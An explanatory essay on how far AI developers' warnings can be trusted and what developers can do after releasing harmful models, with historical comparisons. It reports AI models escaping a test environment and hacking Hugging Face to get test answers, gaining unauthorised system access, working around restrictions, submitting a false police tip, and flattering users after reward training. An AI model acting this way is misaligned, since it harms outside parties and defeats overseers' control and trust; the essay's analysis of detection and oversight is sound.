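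The routine fails if users do not install the fix. Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to attack some 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The routine also fails if the finder does not want the flaw repaired. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly known about the Windows flaw for years and kept it for its own use.

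### Why the encryption controls gave way

The government warned about the dangers of encryption, while the inventors wanted it released. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key even if others are listening. British government mathematicians had found similar methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but others still rediscovered them. The NSA feared that criminals and hostile states would send messages it could not read. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence.

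In the 1990s companies could usually export mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and in 1995 a French researcher searched through enough of them to break one in eight days. A 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion (2⁸⁸) times as many possibilities.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the code as a book in 1995. Volunteers abroad later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

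By then the controls mainly restricted American companies. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and software companies complained to Congress about lost sales. A federal judge had also ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech protected by the Constitution. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

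The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, as ransomware gangs do today. But limits on American exports could not keep encryption from criminals, and they left ordinary people with weaker protection. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade keys.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

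An open-weight model is in much the same position as PGP or ELIZA, because nobody can withdraw the copies. A hosted model is more like Instagram, which one company can change for everyone. The lawsuits suggest that such a company may leave a harmful feature in place for years if the feature makes money, even when its own staff object.

A flaw in ordinary software is usually in particular lines of code, so security engineers can correct those lines and test the result. AI developers mostly can't do this, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights and nobody can yet reliably find the ones responsible for a fault. Retraining may suppress the fault in tests without removing it, or may cause another.

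Most earlier software also did only what its programmers had written. Morris's worm could not break into a computer by a method he had not programmed, and infinite scroll cannot switch to a better way of keeping someone watching. Wiener's warning about machines that find their own ways to achieve a badly chosen goal applies much better to AI agents than to most software written in the sixty years after it.

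Governments may find AI easier to restrict than encryption in one respect. PGP ran on a home computer, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so governments could slow the development of new models by controlling the chip supply.

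## How do AI developers' warnings compare with earlier ones, and should they be believed?

Joseph Weizenbaum and Aza Raskin warned about products that other people were selling. The best-known warnings about AI now come from people who run the companies that sell it and who plan to keep building it. They know the technology better than almost anyone, and they stand to gain or lose enormous sums depending on what the public and governments think of it.

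### From Hinton to the July letter

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. The science writer Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton wanted to be freer to "talk about the dangers of AI".

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Well-known researchers signed both. But according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the call for a pause, while the leaders of all the major companies supported the May statement, which asked for no restrictions.

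Employees had more trouble speaking publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to the New Statesman (2026).

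In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

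On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although Deseret News reported that they had.

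*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early tally based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees didn't sign, but a much larger share of the senior scientists did.

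The letter's wording was mild enough for people with very different fears to accept. Nate Soares, president of the research institute MIRI, objected to its opening line, that a better future was possible but "not guaranteed". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and its engineers would not start by praising the commute. The blogger thezvi agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought a blunter one would have had fewer signers. The long and varied list of signers is therefore evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence of how likely they think a disaster is.

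### A week in September

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He gave two reasons for continuing to build: OpenAI could stay at the forefront only by automating its research, and the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. He called defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but wrote that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He hoped developers would slow down voluntarily until they had agreed on common safety standards. OpenAI paired the essay with a post about its progress in automating research. Three days earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, and it had already begun training a stronger one.

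On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and more than 100 million people saw his posts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had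 not explained what anyone should do about the danger.

Four days later Amodei called for AI to improve more slowly, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which he thought had sped up progress sharply since the summer. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and no better aligned, could be able to take over the whole internet. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and the governments of those countries to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

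His rivals agreed within a day or so. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators similar access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed to the right path (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*).

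The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes US President Donald Trump blaming "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already ruled out a pause because China would not join one.

### How these warnings differ from earlier ones

| Who warned | Timing | Went on building? | Who controlled the technology | Money at stake for the warner |
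|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, 1889 | After rivals had installed alternating current | Yes, but a competing system | Private companies | His company's sales |
| Szilard and his Chicago colleagues, 1939–45 | Before the first bomb | Yes, for most of the war | The US government | Very little |
| Berg's committee, 1974 | As the experiments became possible | Yes, apart from a few experiments | Mostly universities with public grants | Little at first |
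| Raskin, 2018 | Twelve years after release | No | Anyone who could copy it | Little |
| Pachocki and Amodei, 2026 | After releasing today's models, before building the ones they fear most | Yes | Their own companies and a few rivals | Shares in companies seeking valuations above $1 trillion |

Amodei's account of his timing closely fits the Collingridge dilemma. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is reasonable as a point about research, but by the time the models were worth studying, the companies had committed hundreds of billions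 of dollars and had rivals close behind.

Leo Szilard also feared the atomic bomb but worked on it because he expected Germany to build it otherwise. AI developers give much the same reason, but they cite other companies or China. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the causes. Szilard's fear of a German bomb was reasonable but turned out to be mistaken, and Coxon thought AI companies might also be overestimating their rivals. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

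Amodei adds a reason that Szilard did not have, which is that Anthropic can push its rivals to adopt safety practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When someone turns down a rival to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the rival so. After a few such refusals, he writes, the rival usually becomes interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The argument depends on whether the safety benefit outweighs the added speed, and nobody can check this because there is no AI industry without Anthropic to compare. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

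The biggest practical difference is that Amodei and Altman run the companies whose models they are worried about, and can delay the next one. Szilard could not decide what the army did with the bomb, and Raskin could not change Instagram. Amodei and Altman have done some of this, and Anthropic recently put off training its next model by six weeks. They say they don't stop because their rivals would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. That explains why they want governments to act, but it doesn't explain everything they do, because a company in this position could still support binding rules in every legislature that considers them.

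AI developers' forecasts also cover much shorter periods. Norbert Wiener told the car workers' union that automation would cause mass unemployment in ten to twenty years, and the Franck Report predicted that other countries would catch up with the American bomb in three or four. Amodei forecast that an AI could be capable of seizing the internet in 6 to 12 months. If he is right, there is no time for the slow cycle of accident, investigation and new rules that made boilers safe. People will find out quickly if he is wrong, though a forecast that something "could be capable" of an attack is hard to prove false.

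### Is this unprecedented?

Most of what AI developers are doing in issuing these warnings is not new. Seventy scientists signed Szilard's petition in 1945, and more than 9,000 signed Linus Pauling's against nuclear testing. Deseret News collected comparisons that some of the July signers made themselves. Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists had feared igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. That is unfair to them, since they did the calculations first and concluded it could not happen. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind recalled that the builders of the first nuclear reactor gave it control rods to govern its speed, and wanted the same for AI. But the July signers were asking for controls that nobody has invented, whereas Enrico Fermi's team understood the reaction well enough to predict what moving a rod would do.

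People with a financial interest have given warnings before. Edison did, and so did Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who signed the letter on gene splicing a few months before Stanford applied to patent their technique. Perhaps the closest precedent is Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In 2000 he wrote in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, and that his own work on computers might be helping to bring this about. He stayed at Sun for three more years, but Sun sold servers and software, which he didn't consider dangerous in themselves.

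For the first time in this history, the heads of several competing companies are warning about future versions of their own main product while selling the current version and raising money to build the next. Edison, by contrast, attacked his rival's alternating current. The earlier cases therefore don't show how far to trust people in this position, and readers have to judge the warnings on other evidence.

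### Are the warnings advertising?

A developer who says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reports that sceptics see the warnings as partly meant to make AI seem all-powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as partly a "positioning statement". Anthropic has always marketed itself as the careful company, so a frightening account of AI supports its brand. In June it also applied confidentially to sell shares to the public, and was reportedly hoping for a valuation approaching $2 trillion.

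The theory explains vague warnings better than specific ones. "AI could be dangerous" might impress a customer. But Hubinger said that his employer doesn't know how to control what it is trying to build, which is a strange thing to advertise, especially just before a share sale, when the company has to tell investors about its risks. The Hugging Face attack may have made OpenAI's models look clever, but it also showed that the company had lost track of what they were doing, and another company's security staff caught the models.

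The dates also count against the idea that the fear is only marketing. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Hinton issued his warnings after leaving his job at Google. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He does still own shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he was worried about what competition would make it do later.

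None of this proves that the warnings are correct. Edison probably believed most of what he wrote about alternating current, but he was still wrong about buried wires. Conversely, Samrat X and Sharma point out that AI may be dangerous even if the heads of AI companies are trying to fool the public.

### Would the rules suit the companies asking for them?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the legislation Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. He meant that a company was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had made a similar charge in September, writing that Amodei's argument would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

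There are good reasons to worry about this. Testing, audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they take a much bigger share of a small company's money. Developers of open-weight models could not comply with rules that require them to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt companies trying to catch up. According to Willison, Anthropic did not sign a letter in which much of the industry defended open-weight models, though it says it has never advocated banning them. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

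But a limit on how fast the best models improve would restrict the leading companies first and give everyone else time to catch up. The companies also have a more ordinary reason to want settled rules. Over the summer, officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another, and had explained little about the standards they were applying. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as improvised regulation by an administration that publicly opposed regulating AI.

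Another critic, Alex Bores of the New York State Assembly, thinks the companies want fewer rules than they claim. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki suggested outside auditors as one way to enforce safety standards. If Bores is right about the lobbying, OpenAI was opposing something close to what its chief scientist suggested.

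Bores's charge is more damaging than Sacks's. A company that warns about a danger and then works against the remedy leaves the public unprotected, but a rule can protect the public even if it also helps the company that asked for it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, endorsed international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer.

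### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Ball thinks the public has accepted the industry's story too easily. In his view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He is dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. He thinks arguing over whether the risk is 5% or 10% already concedes too much.

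Bender and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had made a related criticism of the pause letter in 2023. They argued that speculation about powerful future AI distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But legislators and journalists have limited time,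 so the warnings could still crowd other problems out of a parliament or a newspaper. The experiments also didn't test the effect of different speakers, so they don't show whether people find a warning more convincing when it comes from someone who builds AI.

Ball is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an authority on everything it might do to society, as Alexander Fleming's mistakes about resistance showed. But the people who train AI models know things that outsiders can't, such as how often the models cheat in tests and how much of the research the models now do. Ignoring these people because they are insiders would mean losing that evidence.

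### Warnings that cost something

A warning is easier to believe when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but the heads of AI companies had given up very little by September, when most of them agreed with Amodei in a sentence or two. Anthropic has since given up more by delaying its next model and moving over 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

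Critics don't think this is enough. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping, in February, its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers fear AI and others want it to advance faster, but they could all accuse Anthropic of inconsistency even if they disagreed about whether its warnings are true.

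The charge is fair as a description of Anthropic's conduct. Amodei's reply, in effect, is that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. His conduct is weak evidence of whether he believes this, because a sincere believer and someone mainly interested in winning could both behave exactly as he does.

Employees who speak out can also face consequences they did not choose. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR,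 an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. All three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. A company needs to protect secrets, even from people with good intentions. But the dismissals came less than a month after Altman promised outside evaluators more access, and other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. Robert Oppenheimer and Alvin Weinberg also lost their positions for several reasons, but their colleagues could still conclude that speaking up was risky.

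People with no stake in the companies have also warned about AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates. A wish to promote Anthropic can't explain all those signatures. But most of the signers have never seen an unreleased model and depend on the companies for much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 50,000 independent judgments would be.

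### Which claims deserve belief?

Some of the claims in AI developers' warnings are much better supported than others. The best supported is that developers cannot yet reliably stop their models from doing harmful things nobody asked for. Hugging Face independently detected one such attack, and several companies have admitted to others even though doing so embarrassed them. Allan Mazur found that sound warnings tended to come from ordinary research rather than campaigns, and this warning came from routine testing.

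The claim that AI is speeding up its own development is harder to check, because the companies hold most of the figures and choose which to publish. It should be believed provisionally, and outside evaluators with real access could confirm or correct it.

The probabilities of extinction deserve much less weight. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make one. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe from AI in general, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. The second figure can't be higher if the answers are consistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely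 to reply. The estimates are evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but not a reliable measure of how likely it is. Still, a society doesn't need a precise figure to justify precautions against a harm it could not undo.

The remedies that AI developers propose need the most scrutiny. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended Amodei's January essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but earlier creators were usually better at warning than at proposing remedies. James Watt, Edison and Fleming each saw a real danger and proposed a largely mistaken remedy, and Watt's and Edison's remedies would also have helped their own companies. The AI proposal that best fits this pattern is that careful companies should stay ahead in the AI race, because it depends on the developers' judgement of themselves and their rivals,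 and they would profit from it even if they were wrong.

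## What can an AI developer still do about a risk it has released?

The heads of AI companies already control the models they sell, though they mostly ask for limits on models that nobody has built yet. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update in about a day, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A car maker with a faulty part may need years to reach most of its customers.

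After releasing a harmful model, a developer can detect the harm, contain it, notify the people affected, repair the fault, withdraw the model and remedy the damage. All six steps are possible with a hosted model, because the developer or a partner runs it. The developer of an open-weight model can do much less, because people run their own copies. But control over a model helps only once the developer knows something is wrong, and in several recent cases developers took weeks or months to find out.

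### Detecting the harm

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong.

OpenAI explained why its tests had missed the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of the cause was probably a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like being agreed with, so the model learned to agree. When OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, they seemed to like it, perhaps for the same reason. If so, the model's flattery had improved the trial's results. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which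 it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI still noticed within days, because the flattery was common and anyone could see it. Rare faults are much harder to find.

### A hypothetical example: one harmful output in a million

Suppose a hosted model has 100 million conversations a day and gives one harmful output per million, or 100 a day. If the developer takes 4 days to find the fault and stop the harmful outputs, the model will have produced 400 of them. If the developer takes 60 days, it will have produced 6,000.

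Testing before release would probably miss this fault. The chance of seeing no harmful output in *n* test conversations is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100,000 conversations. For a 95% chance of seeing one example, testers would need about three million conversations, as many as the public would have in 43 minutes.

After release, the developer has plenty of examples of harmful output but has to find them. An automatic filter might catch 99% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in a thousand. If 100 of about 100 million daily conversations were harmful, the filter would catch 99 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Staff would have to read roughly a thousand flagged conversations to find one real case.

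If the model were open-weight, its developer would not see the conversations people had on their own machines. The harm would also continue after somebody found the fault. If half of the use stayed on old copies, those copies would still produce 50 harmful outputs a day.

### Searching the logs

Anthropic had to search on this scale in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

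Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as the first four. The search was thorough, but using Claude to check Claude's conduct may leave blind spots.

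Nineteen days after publishing those results, Anthropic found a milder but more embarrassing incident. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company sells, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

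The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

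The attack on Hugging Face came to light sooner, but mainly because the victim noticed it. According to a timeline by the security company Rescana, the intrusion began on 11 July and Hugging Face contained it on 13 July. OpenAI found supporting evidence in its own logs on 18 and 19 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally, while Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, cites a Reuters investigation whose sources said the company did not notice for a week. Both accounts may be true. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI staff had traced the breach to tests of an unreleased model on 7 May.

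| Case | Harm began | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Within about a week |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July 2026 | 18–19 July | 20 July |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

The three incidents from 2026 all happened in developers' own tests, where the company kept the logs and had no customers' privacy to protect. Finding the same conduct among customers is probably harder, and it would be harder still with an open-weight model. When Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, the company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could identify the agent because it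 had logs. If criminals had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had logs to check.

### Containing it

A developer can contain the harm before it fully understands the cause. Late on 27 April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the model's flattery, before OpenAI had replaced the model.

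In July 2026, Hugging Face contained an attack on its own systems. The company was using a language model to separate real security alerts from the daily noise, and this flagged the break-in. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. OpenAI says Hugging Face used its own open-source models for this reconstruction. Despite the worries about open models, this counts in their favour, since a victim could use them without asking the company whose models had attacked it.

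OpenAI then tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its research. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the breach had also forced the company to pause model training. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In October, it also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. These measures are crude, but a developer can take them without anyone's permission.

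Containing an open-weight model is up to whoever runs it. TechInformed cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should decide who will monitor an AI agent, and who can stop it, before connecting it to real data. That is good advice, but people who want to misuse a model won't follow it.

The developer has some influence over companies that rent out its model. The licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The model's weights are about 1.4 terabytes and need expensive chips to run, so many users will go through a host that could cut them off. But the licence lets organisations run the model internally without such an agreement, and criminals have little reason to respect a licence.

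### Notifying people

People need to know about a failure so that they can protect themselves. After the July attack, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. It did so on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI's models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services, and the company said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. The models had reached the internet through a software flaw, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker, following the usual practice of coordinated disclosure.

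Public reports have to leave some things out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations whose sites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot easily check the company's statement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic told each government agency involved and briefed the White House, which now requires such disclosures.

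The developer of a hosted model can message every account holder. Moonshot can post a warning about Kimi K3, but it has no complete list of the people who have a copy. The warning would help careful users, but it would also tell attackers which version to keep.

### Repairing the fault

A developer can rarely find and correct the weights responsible for a fault, so it usually changes the training and tests the model again. Anthropic said most of the behaviour in its October report was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. That is a more modest promise than a software company makes when it fixes a bug. Persistence is also hard to remove because customers want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong.

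After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI fixed its procedures as well as its model. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality or honesty even when the measurements looked good, and considered letting volunteers try some updates early. Such changes may do more lasting good than correcting one model, because they apply to every later model.

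The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and hope people switch. Ordinary users often have a reason to switch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's own stress test, false claims fell from 23.4% in Kimi K3 to 8.3% in its successor. But the new version was also much better at hacking, so people who downloaded it for its accuracy got a more dangerous model.

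### Withdrawing the model

OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on 28 April 2025. The rollback took about 24 hours because switching everyone at once might have made the service unstable. Withdrawing the newer version was easy because OpenAI still had an earlier one that people had been happy with a few days before.

Withdrawing a model is harder when users are attached to it. In August 2025 OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. OpenAI had not removed the model because it was dangerous, and presumably would have held firm if it had. Still, the developer of a popular model will feel some pressure to call an uncertain risk acceptable.

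Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already produced. Code it wrote stays in other people's software, and people may already have acted on its advice.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have it. Forkast points out that people can run Kimi K3 on computers with no network connection, where no one can monitor it. People already share versions of open-weight models altered to refuse almost nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the growing hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

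### Making good the damage

Developers have said the least about this step. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate the breach and gave it access to a programme that lets trusted defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies already knew each other and had good reasons to cooperate. A small business that lost its data to an AI agent might have a harder time getting help.

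In its account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI promised better tests and clearer announcements, but offered nothing to users who had already acted on the model's encouragement. It would have been hard to decide whom to help, since someone who quit a job after talking to ChatGPT might have quit anyway.

People harmed by an open-weight model may never learn which model it was or who was running it. Even if they identify the developer, it can reply that somebody else altered the model and chose how to use it. This is often a fair answer, but it means that only the culprit, who may be impossible to find, is left to compensate them.

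### How recalls and drug monitoring compare

Car makers recall faulty vehicles by writing to registered owners and offering a free repair. The US road safety regulator counts about 67 million recalled airbags made by Takata, some of which exploded and threw metal at people in the cars. Years later, many owners still had not brought in their cars. OpenAI's rollback needed no action from users, so hosted models are much easier to recall than cars.

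With open-weight models, the comparison fails for a different reason. A recall can't work if the people who matter most want to keep the defect. Car owners want a safe airbag, and the factory makes no more faulty ones once it stops production. But someone who downloads a model to hack wants the ability that the developer would like to remove, and can copy the file as often as they like.

Drug regulators have a better approach to detection. A trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 100,000, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors, patients and drug makers after a drug goes on sale. Analysts then look for injuries that people report more often with one drug than with others. AI developers could similarly pool their reports, so that a fault two companies had each seen once would stand out sooner.

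This works best for unusual injuries. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller for one. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo. An earlier trial had raised suspicions in 2000. Flattery from a chatbot may cause harm that is similarly hard to spot, because people also make bad decisions without a chatbot. To measure the effect, a developer would have to compare what happens to similar people who use different versions of the chatbot, but it usually knows nothing about users' lives beyond their conversations.

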